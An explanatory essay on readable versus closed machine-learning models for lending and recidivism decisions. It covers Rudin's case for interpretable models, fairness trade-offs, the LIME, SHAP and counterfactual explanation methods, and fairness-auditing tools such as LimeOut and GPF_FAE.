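On the Broward County data, the four-line rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. This reflects poorly on COMPAS, a commercial product with over 130 inputs, but it doesn't show that the list matches the best possible classifier, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment on ProPublica's data, also from Broward County, the most accurate classifier was five percentage points more accurate than one using only prior offences, which gives some idea of the room for improvement.

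Credit data allow a more direct comparison. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a closed model of loan default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these results on the competition's data:

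| Model | Readable | Correct on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | Yes | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | No | 72.7% |
| Boosted trees (many trees combined) | No | 72.3% |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | Yes | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 72.2% |
| Single decision tree with seven endpoints | Yes | About 72% |
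| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 69.7% |

Most of these figures varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so their ranking means little. Closed models had no visible advantage on this dataset, although its providers had expected them to win. The results don't rule out a small advantage, and one percentage point amounts to 10,000 of every million applicants.

Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but power engineers who could read the model spotted problems in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

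Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, seriously challenge that claim. They can make predictions for a new table without further training. The developers of one such model, TabPFN, reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it took a few seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. That result is an average over many kinds of data, so a lender can't infer from it how much accuracy it would gain on credit records. But a lender can no longer assume that newer closed models offer no advantage on tables.

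Making a model very short also makes its predictions worse. Langlade and colleagues measured how much worse scorecards did than the best possible scorecard, as a percentage of the gap between that scorecard and a baseline that predicts the most common outcome for everyone. On the Broward County data, a scorecard needed at least 14 non-zero weights to lose no more than 1% of that gap, but only five to lose no more than 20%.

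Rudin suggests forbidding closed models for some high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a closed model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This looks easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to prove that an equally accurate readable model exists. But a company selling a closed model has little reason to try hard to build an accurate readable one.

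### Text, images and language models

The argument from noise does not apply to images, because if a photograph contains a chair, the right label is always "chair". Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language. A short list of rules about individual pixels would also be useless.

For images, Rudin proposes building a different kind of readability into the network. One design classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The network actually uses these comparisons to classify the bird, but it also learns what counts as "similar", and a person can't read that part.

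Many consequential decisions now depend on text, such as a CV or a letter supporting a benefit claim. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that many institutions can no longer choose Rudin's remedy, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes having the language model extract facts from the documents, such as a claimant's income and residency, and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts relate to one another, with explicit probabilities. Experts would write the diagram in advance, and a claimant could challenge any part of it.

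The proposal is still a design, and Leonelli says turning language into the diagram's categories is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the readable part will work correctly but use the wrong income. A claimant who could see the extracted income would still have a good chance of noticing the mistake. Where the relevant facts are already in a table, as they are for most loans, an institution still has the choice Rudin describes.

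### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's objection

People often favour readable models because bias is easier to spot in them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group. They make three main assumptions:

- Merit depends on people's features and not on their group. Applicants with identical features are equally likely to repay, whether they belong to group A or group D.
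- Group D is disadvantaged at every level. The better a set of features is, the smaller D's share of the people who have it.
- A simple model sorts people into boxes by looking at some features and ignoring others, and everyone in a box gets the average score for that box. Small decision trees do this.

Suppose a lender looks only at income and ignores savings. Among its applicants are 200 people with high incomes:

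| | Group A | Group D | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 60 | 20 | 90% |
| Without savings | 40 | 80 | 50% |

The simple model gives all 200 the same score, since on average 66% would repay. If the lender has money for 110 loans and draws lots, it can expect to lend to 55 people from each group and have about 73 borrowers repay. If it instead lends first to the 20 members of D with savings and draws lots among everyone else for the other 90 loans, it can expect to lend to 60 people from D and 50 from A, and have 75 repay. The second rule is more complicated, but it is better for both the lender and group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, on their assumptions, every simple model has a more complex alternative that is at least as good for both however many people the lender accepts, and strictly better for both for some numbers.

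Their other result is that ignoring savings gives a lender interested only in repayment an incentive to prefer members of A. If the lender learns each applicant's group but still ignores savings, it will find that 74% of A and only 58% of D would repay, and it will turn away members of D who have savings and are very good risks. If it had counted savings, knowing the group would not have improved its predictions. Where the law forbids using the group, the lender has the same incentive to use a proxy such as a postcode.

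Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers who couldn't see an applicant's record guessed it from race.

The result about better rivals has a serious limitation as advice to lenders. The improved rule puts savers from D ahead of savers from A who are just as likely to repay. If the groups are ethnic, this would usually risk breaking discrimination law. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that groups can also be regions or school backgrounds, which institutions often may consider, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a prohibition. But a lender that has to ignore group membership can only put all 80 savers first, and just 20 of them belong to D. With 80 loans to give, switching from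 the simple model to this rule would raise the expected number of repayments from about 53 to 72 but cut D's loans from 40 to 20, so the simple model is the more equal of the two lawful options in this example.

A defender of readable models can also reply that this scorecard should include savings. Leaving them out reduces accuracy so much that the resulting model would fall outside any reasonable Rashomon set, and an algorithm searching for the best short model would include them. This reply is weaker for inputs that add little accuracy overall but matter a great deal to a few members of D.

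The proof also does not cover linear scorecards, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave as an open question. It requires more than D having lower average merit than A. They construct a case in which A has the higher average merit overall, but D has the higher average among people with a given value of one input. In that case, no other model is better on both counts than a simple model that uses this input and the group.

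Experiments give mixed results on whether readable models are fair. On American census data, Langlade and colleagues found that, at their loosest accuracy tolerance, every scorecard with fewer than 20 non-zero weights predicted high incomes more often for men than for women. Among people who actually had high incomes, some short scorecards did not favour men. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) sets out to measure the "price of interpretability". Ferry and colleagues report from the wider literature that, at a given level of fairness, more readable models often predict less well, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. Choosing how short to make a model therefore partly involves choosing how fair it will be.

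### Readable but unfair

Three models that people can easily read base their predictions partly on sex, age or immigration status. The Taiwanese scorecard rates a woman as a worse risk than a man with the same payment record. The Florida rule list predicts an arrest for every man of 19, including those who have never committed an offence, but not for a woman of 19 with a clean record. A hand-made parole scorecard from 1928 gave people points towards a prediction of failure for being a "recent immigrant".

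People can object to a specific line in a model they can read. A customer can challenge the two points for being female, and a regulator can order the company to remove them. The woman in the earlier example would then score 0, the same as the man. Someone might also ask why a university education counts against a borrower. But people can't tell from the scorecard alone whether any of its other inputs is a proxy for sex. The regulator would need data about the customers to find out, just as the invented lender's applicants would need to know who lives in the postcode.

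A company can also look for a fairer model in the Rashomon set, the models that are about equally accurate. For small decision trees, Rudin and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists every good one, and a tool for browsing the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. Langlade and colleagues instead calculate the largest and smallest gaps between groups that any model of a given size and accuracy can produce. They tried this on the Taiwanese data with small decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin. Among models very close to the best accuracy, some predicted default 28 percentage points more often for women than for men, and others 19 points less often. These figures are averages over training samples of only 500 people, and they varied a lot between samples. Still, a company with such a wide choice can hardly say that accuracy forced it to use the model that was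 worst for women, though it could also misuse the search to find that model.

A company might instead argue that keeping its model readable made a disparity unavoidable. With at most nine non-zero weights and a fairly strict accuracy requirement, even the scorecard most favourable to women predicted default slightly more often for them than for men on average. Langlade and colleagues call discrimination "certifiably inevitable" under those limits and suggest that companies could use such findings to defend a disparity as a business necessity. The evidence for this example is weak, since the average gap was about one percentage point and varied by about eleven points between samples. Equal rates also became achievable when the scorecard was allowed 15 weights, which is still few enough to read.

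## The view that a closed model can be explained afterwards

Suppose a lender already uses a neural network that predicts defaults better than any readable model its staff can build. Rudin would have the lender look harder for a readable one. The lender could instead keep the network and run separate software that explains each refusal.

The software doesn't alter the network, so the lender loses no accuracy. It also needs very little access to the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a method that feeds data into a model and reads the output without examining the model's internals. Such a method works on models already in use and on kinds that haven't been invented yet.

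Explanations can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts not used in training. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. It classified only 57% of a new set of websites correctly.

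Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, add that an explanation can be short and keep most of the model secret. Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of a specific decision, and with Russell they proposed a kind of explanation that companies might be willing to give anyway. They argue that it should help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that none of this requires describing the model's inner workings. Even a small network they trained to predict law students' grades had 941 weights, while people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan takes one sentence and reveals little about the model.

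How much such an explanation reveals depends on the model. If the invented lender told its applicant that 10,000 more income, 10,000 less debt or a different postcode would each have been just enough for approval, a competitor could work out that the model gives all three changes equal weight. The same kind of explanation would leave most of a network with millions of weights hidden.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues call their method LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. To explain a refusal, the software does the following:

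1. It invents thousands of applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's data.
2. It runs each of them through the model and records the score.
3. It gives each a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few inputs.
5. It reports the linear model's coefficients as the contributions of those inputs.

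In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the closed model, z is an invented applicant and z′ is a simplified description of that applicant. The squared term measures how far the simple model's score is from the real one. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to cap the number of inputs in the explanation. The weight is

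π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

where D is the distance between the invented applicant and the real one, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If σ is 1, an invented applicant at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.02.

*LIMEOUT* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) explains that, for tables of data, the software divides each numerical input into ranges. It then describes each invented applicant with a 1 for every input in the same range as the real applicant's and a 0 for every other input. The coefficient for debt therefore estimates how much the score depends on having a debt in the real applicant's range.

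Somebody has to choose σ. If it is too large, distant cases count as much as close ones and no straight line fits them all. If it is too small, so few cases carry any weight that almost any model fits them. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model matches the closed one on the invented cases and showing users the result.

LIME has a drawback for explaining loan refusals. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, point out that a refused applicant may be very different from anyone the lender would approve. A line fitted close to the refused applicant may therefore reveal little about how that applicant differs from approved ones. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, preferred a method that compares refused and approved applicants directly.

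### SHAP and Shapley values

That method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on one another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the idea to classifiers under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides among them the gap between one person's score and the average score.

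Imagine learning an applicant's details one at a time and revising the expected score after each. The change that follows an input is its contribution, but this can depend on which inputs came earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order. For input i, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is a person's expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one input, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

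For a linear formula with inputs that are independent of one another, the order doesn't matter and the calculation shrinks to

φᵢ = weight of i × (the person's value − the average value)

In a different pool of applicants from the one in the Regulation B example, the average income is 30,000, the average debt is 10,000 and half the applicants live in the penalised postcode. The average score is therefore 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. The refused applicant scored 0.

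| | Applicant | Average | Weight in formula | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Debt | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Postcode | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Score | 0 | 1.5 | | −1.5 |

The attributions add up to −1.5, the gap between 0 and 1.5. SHAP values always account for the whole gap in this way, but LIME's coefficients may not.

Requiring the factors' contributions to add up to the difference between two scores doesn't determine how to divide that difference. Suppose a model deducts 2 points only from people who have both a large debt and a home in a certain postcode. Starting from someone who has neither, adding the debt first changes nothing, and adding the postcode then lowers the score by 2 points. In the opposite order, the debt lowers it by 2. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each factor −1, although removing either one from someone who has both would restore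 the full 2 points.

Lundberg and Lee prove that there is only one way to divide a model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the whole, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model comes to depend on it more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof takes as given v, the value assigned to each set of known inputs, so people still have to decide how to treat the unknown inputs.

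That decision can affect whether ethnicity appears in an explanation. Suppose the lender recorded ethnicity but gave it no weight, and the refused applicant belongs to group B, 80% of whom live in the postcode. For simplicity, suppose also that income and debt are unrelated to ethnicity and postcode. One version of SHAP fills in unknown inputs from the whole pool of applicants, regardless of the person's known inputs. It assigns 0 to ethnicity and −0.5 to the postcode.

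Lundberg and Lee's own definition fills in the unknown inputs from people who share the known ones. Learning first that the applicant belongs to ethnic group B lowers the expected score by 0.3, because the applicant probably lives in the postcode. If the postcode is already known, learning their ethnicity doesn't change the score. Averaging the two orders gives ethnicity a contribution of −0.15 and the postcode −0.35.

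Both versions add up to the same total. The first correctly shows that the formula ignores ethnicity. The second reflects the link between ethnicity and postcode, but a reader could easily take it to mean the lender penalises group B directly.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of inputs, which means 8 sets for three inputs and over a million for 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer a shortcut called Kernel SHAP. It fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values and without a penalty for complexity. In practice, it estimates these values from a sample of the sets.

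### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Wachter and colleagues' method skips contributions and looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different decision. If x is the person's data and y′ is the score they needed, the software searches for new data x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises moving far from the person's real data. The software starts from random values of x′, improves them step by step and raises λ until the score is close enough to the required one. Different starting values can lead to different answers, which gives the person several options.

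The result depends heavily on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median distance of people's values for input k from the median value. A change therefore counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The formula also tends to change few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

The refused applicant needed one more point. An income of 40,000, a debt of 10,000 or a home outside the postcode would each have brought approval. Suppose the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 20,000 for income and 5,000 for debt. The distance of each change is its size divided by the MAD, so earning 10,000 more is a distance of 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5, while owing 10,000 less is 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2. Leaving the postcode is also 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, since half the applicants live there and its MAD is 0.5. If the software reported only the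 closest counterfactual, the applicant would learn that a higher income would have brought approval, but not that living outside the postcode would have done so too.

Wachter and colleagues' law school example shows that a poorly chosen distance can produce impossible results. They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade. With an unadjusted distance, a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 would have needed an 8.4. With the recommended distance, the average stayed the same and the entrance exam score changed instead.

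For two black students, the counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white, which is direct evidence that the network used race. The counterfactuals for the white students never changed race, although the same network had scored those students. A counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is therefore not evidence that the model does not use it.

Counterfactuals are also a natural starting point for recourse, the steps a person can take to get a different decision in future. But they hold everything else constant, while a person's other circumstances change over time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman of 32 who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she needs $14,000. She might get a pay rise, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan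 assumes that being older, earning more or saving more than $14,000 won't count against her, and with a complex model any of these assumptions can be false.

Günther and colleagues want lenders to state the limits of their advice. In the example they wrote for a simple classifier trained on German credit records, the lender advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, but warns that this is only certain to work if the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. The lender could also retrain its model before the applicant returns, so the applicant can rely on a counterfactual only if the lender agrees to honour it.

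### Why an attribution depends on the comparison

SHAP gave the applicant's income an attribution of zero, yet an extra 10,000 in income would have secured the loan. Both results are correct. The attribution explains why this applicant scored lower than the average applicant, and income did not contribute to that difference because both had the same income. The counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision, whether or not the applicant's income was unusual.

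An attribution therefore changes with the comparison group, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. When the applicant is compared with the people who only just passed in the Regulation B example, debt changes from the main reason for the low score to a slight point in the applicant's favour, and the postcode becomes the main reason.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason given for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, then with the narrow passes that the model treated as most similar. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%, so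 the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

In one example, an applicant chosen as an extreme case had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with the random sample, the missed payments were the main reason, and credit use counted very slightly in the applicant's favour. The most similar people had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their credit on average, so when the applicant was compared with them, heavy credit use became the main reason.

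The second comparison may give more useful advice, since nobody can undo a missed payment. But comparing an applicant with similar people can also hide a proxy. If the invented lender compared its applicant only with approved people from the same postcode, the postcode's attribution would be zero.

### Reasons for an adverse action notice

A US lender that refuses credit must be able to state its principal reasons, and attributions can help identify them when the model is complex. In Nair and colleagues' procedure, the lender chooses an approved profile for comparison, uses Shapley's method to divide the difference in predicted risk between the applicant and that profile among the inputs, combines inputs that measure much the same thing, and reports the largest contributions. Lenders usually match each contribution to a reason code, which stands for a stock phrase such as "length of credit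 history".

Nair and colleagues tested this on a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated credit card customers. Applicants were refused if their predicted risk of default was above 25%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the comparison profile. The researchers measured the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default. The applicant's short credit history accounted for 59% of the gap. Two counts of recent credit checks accounted for 31% and 6%, and because the counts overlapped, the researchers combined them into a single reason accounting for 36%. The refusal notice would give these two reasons, and the applicant would not need to know how the network worked.

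*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this procedure, for which Wells Fargo later sought a patent. The paper argues that the comparison profile should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their example used a much safer profile.

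Shanklin and colleagues also show that dividing a shared effect between factors can keep those factors out of the notice. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5. Shapley's method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and credit checks. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would see no reason in the notice to check it.

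Ranking factors by what each would change alone isn't a complete solution either. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. A lender could reduce the problem by checking its chosen reasons against a few counterfactuals before sending the notice.

### From single decisions to the whole model

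LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals all produce local explanations, which each cover one decision. A regulator or the lender's own staff may want a global explanation of how the model treats everyone. The usual approach is to explain many decisions and combine the results.

The simplest way to summarise the whole model is to average each input's attributions across applicants, ignoring their signs. With the signs kept, the invented lender's postcode would average zero, because it gets −0.5 for the half of applicants who live there and +0.5 for the other half. Without them, the average is 0.5. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) gives a global list for a classifier trained on German credit records. The largest contribution came from an input that combines marital status and sex, narrowly ahead of property and credit history.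 A single applicant's explanation might not reveal this warning sign.

Averages can hide inputs that matter a great deal to a few people. If the lender also deducted 5 points for bankruptcy, and 1% of applicants had been bankrupt, the average attribution would be only about 0.1. Bankruptcy would rank far below the postcode, although it would decide the outcome for nearly every applicant who had been bankrupt.

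Ribeiro and colleagues instead show people a small set of complete explanations. Their algorithm, submodular pick, scores each input by how much it contributes across all the explanations. It then picks cases one at a time, choosing the case whose inputs not yet shown have the greatest total importance. This avoids showing ten applicants whom the lender refused for the same reason. The algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible coverage, measured by the total importance of the inputs shown. The selection can still omit a rare input such as bankruptcy if people have time to read only a few cases.

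## Tools that use explanations to find and reduce unfairness

A list of a classifier's most important inputs can show that it relies on sex or ethnicity. Someone then has to decide how much reliance is too much and what to do about it. Researchers have built several tools that turn these decisions into calculations. An auditor has to be able to run the classifier on chosen cases to use any of them, but they measure different things:

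| Method | What it measures | What the auditor needs besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping sensitive inputs | Whether inputs that the user calls sensitive are among the most important | The list of sensitive inputs, the training data and the ability to retrain |
| Comparing matched explanations | Whether similar people from two groups have similar explanations | Each person's group, and preferably at least 1,000 people |
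| Dividing up a gap | How much each input adds to the difference between two groups' results | Each person's group |
| Comparing recourse | Whether refused people in two groups would need equally difficult changes | Each person's group, a list of possible changes and often their costs |

The hypothetical lender never asks for anyone's ethnicity, so it would have to collect or estimate that information before using the last three methods to look for ethnic bias.

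### LimeOut: dropping sensitive inputs and averaging

Bhargava and colleagues built LimeOut in 2020. Its user supplies a classifier, the training data and a list of sensitive inputs. The software then does the following:

1. It picks a varied set of cases and explains each one with LIME, which estimates every input's contribution to a single decision.
2. It combines the explanations into a list of the k inputs that contribute most, with k normally set to 10.
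3. If two or more sensitive inputs are on the list, it classifies the model as unfair and continues.
4. It retrains the model without each of those inputs in turn, and then once more without all of them.
5. It averages the retrained models' predictions.

If n sensitive inputs are on the list, there are n + 1 retrained models, and the final prediction for a person x is

P(x) = [P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + Pₙ₊₁(x)] ÷ (n + 1)

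where Pⱼ(x) is the probability that model j gives, for example of x repaying a loan. Deleting all the sensitive inputs would be simpler but often reduces accuracy, and the averaging is meant to prevent that loss.

Bhargava and colleagues tested LimeOut on the Adult dataset, about 45,000 American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated sex, race and marital status as sensitive, and all three were among the ten most important inputs to a logistic regression model.

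| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with all inputs | 82.65% |
| Without sex, race and marital status | 81.97% |
| LimeOut's average of four models | 84.18% |

The contribution of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, on a scale with no natural unit, and race and marital status were no longer among the top ten inputs. On German credit records, deleting three sensitive inputs cut a logistic regression's accuracy from about 75% to 69%, and averaging restored it. Foreign-worker status remained the second most important input, though its contribution fell from 5.40 to 2.59.

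On the census data, the average was more accurate than the original model even though it relied less on informative inputs. Averaging different models often cancels some of their errors, so the gain may have little to do with which inputs the models left out. Averaging four models that each leave out a harmless input, such as working hours, would be a good test of this, but Bhargava and colleagues didn't try it.

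The gain was also smaller in later tests. Alves and colleagues ran LimeOut ten times on each of five datasets, with up to four learning algorithms. The accuracy of logistic regression on the Adult data rose only from 84.5% to 84.9%. Across all the tests, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and the researchers consider these differences statistically negligible. The result is still useful to a lender that wants to rely less on sex without making worse predictions.

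The same tests also measured outcome fairness, where the results were weaker. On the German credit data, most gaps between groups narrowed, but the gap for foreign workers did not. On the Adult data, the gaps hardly changed, and equal opportunity by marital status got worse with logistic regression. Results for law students taking the bar exam also stayed mostly the same. On the mortgage and credit card data, most outcome measures were already fairly good for the models that LimeOut had classified as unfair. A model can therefore rely much less on a sensitive input without its results becoming more equal.

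*Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022) repeated the approach on demographic data with four types of classifier. Again, the classifiers relied less on sensitive inputs without losing accuracy. A professional demographer chose which inputs counted as sensitive, which LimeOut always requires a person to do.

### How the settings affect LimeOut's verdict

The mortgage data used by Alves and colleagues cover about 93,000 American home loans, and the task is to predict which loans are "high-priced". With k set to 10, LimeOut classified every model as fair. With k set to 15, it classified three of the four as unfair. In one of these three, ethnicity was the ninth most important input and race the twelfth. Ethnicity was therefore in the top ten all along, and the model passed only because LimeOut requires two sensitive inputs before it acts. (With just one, removing "each"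 and removing "all" produce the same model, so there is nothing to average.)

Three inputs about the borrowers' ages were also in this model's top 15. They didn't affect the verdict because the researchers had listed only sex, race and ethnicity as sensitive, although American credit law also covers age.

LimeOut's successor, *FixOut*, works with any explanation method that scores inputs, including SHAP. It classifies a model as unfair if even one sensitive input is on the list, so it would have caught this mortgage model at k = 10. In 2021 Alves and colleagues added a way to choose k automatically. The software removes the least important inputs one by one until the kurtosis of the remaining contributions has changed by more than a set amount, α. Kurtosis is a measure of how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

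kurtosis = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [(xᵢ − μ) ÷ σ]⁴

Here the xᵢ are the n contributions, μ is their average and σ their standard deviation.

The user must now choose α instead of k, and this choice can matter just as much. For one type of model trained on the German data, an α of 0.5 kept about ten inputs, and FixOut classified the model as unfair in 49 of 50 runs. An α of 3 kept about one input, and FixOut classified the model as unfair in only 2 of 50 runs. Alves and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.

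The verdict can also depend on how many people's decisions the software explains. With LIME and a random choice of cases, explaining the decisions for five German applicants gave a verdict of unfair in 38 of 50 runs, while explaining 100 gave that verdict every time. An auditor can fix this by explaining more decisions. But the right value of k or α depends on how much reliance on sex or race people are willing to accept, so collecting more data won't determine it.

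Another problem is that the software appears to combine explanations by adding up positive and negative contributions, since the published figures have both signs and grow roughly in proportion to the number of people explained. An input that helps men as much as it hurts women can then cancel out and be left off the list.

### Sensitive inputs and proxies that remain

For n sensitive inputs, LimeOut and FixOut average n + 1 models and remove each input from only two of them. With three sensitive inputs, half of the models still use any given one, and with seven, six of the eight do. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the method when there are many sensitive inputs, and suggest removing related inputs together so that there are fewer models to average. They tested this grouping on classifiers that detect offensive tweets. The importance of every word they targeted fell when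 measured with LIME, but one racial slur moved up the importance ranking when measured with SHAP.

An average that includes models using sex doesn't meet Alves and colleagues' own definition of process fairness, because two applicants who differ only in sex can still get different predictions. If half of the averaged models add ten percentage points to a man's predicted chance of repaying and the rest add none, he still has a five-point advantage. A lender legally barred from considering sex would be safer with the model trained without any sensitive inputs. Using that model would reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point on the Adult data, but by almost six on the German data.

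Proxies are harder to deal with. Bhargava and colleagues write that LimeOut also removes inputs that are highly correlated with the sensitive ones, but the steps and formula they give don't include this. In their Adult results, the final models still use an input called "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". In one test, the contribution of "relationship" rose from 0.22 to 0.41 while the contribution of sex fell from 1.24 to 0.31, perhaps because models that couldn't use sex used "relationship" more.

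The invented lender would pass LimeOut's check because ethnicity isn't one of its inputs. FixOut would flag the postcode if someone listed it as sensitive, but they would already have to suspect it.

### GPF_FAE: comparing the explanations of similar people

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, look for unfairness without relying on a list of suspect inputs. They consider a classifier's process fair if similar people from different groups get their decisions for similar reasons. Their measure, GPF_FAE, stands for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. An auditor calculates it like this:

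1. Pick 50 people at random from group A and find the most similar member of group B for each. Then do the reverse, which makes 100 pairs.
2. Use SHAP to explain the decision for everyone in the pairs, which gives each person a list of numbers, one per input.
3. Measure how far apart the two groups' lists are.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times and measure the distance again after each shuffle.

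For the distance they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

a and a′ are explanations from group A, b and b′ are from group B, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical explanations and approaches 0 as they diverge. If explanations are as similar across the groups as within them, the terms cancel and the distance is about zero.

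GPF_FAE is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one. If the groups' explanations are alike, shuffling changes the distance little, so the value is usually high. The value is close to 0 when the explanations differ a lot, because almost no shuffle produces a distance that large. Wang and colleagues classify a model as unfair if the value is 0.05 or below.

The researchers tested the fairness measure GPF_FAE on neural networks trained on one artificial and eight real datasets. Networks that used only inputs with little connection to the protected attribute scored at least 0.94 on every dataset except the German credit data. Networks built to be unfair scored 0.012 or less, but these low scores are weaker evidence because the researchers used SHAP to confirm that the networks favoured one group, and GPF_FAE also relies on SHAP. A better test used logistic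 regression models in which the researchers set the weight on the protected attribute by hand. As they increased the weight, GPF_FAE fell on every dataset.

A shortage of data caused the exception. The German test set has only 200 people, so many of the "similar" pairs weren't very similar, and a network that should have scored near 1 scored 0.525. Matching people from all 1,000 records raised its score to 0.708.

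GPF_FAE is a p-value, so a value of 0.6 means that the test found no clear difference, not that the model is 60% fair. With fewer pairs, the test sometimes missed the bias in the deliberately unfair networks.

When a model fails, the auditor can repeat the test on one input at a time to find the cause. On the Adult data, this identified sex and "relationship" in every run, so the method found a proxy that nobody had listed. Retraining without these inputs reduced average accuracy from 83.3% to 82.5% and narrowed the gaps in outcomes.

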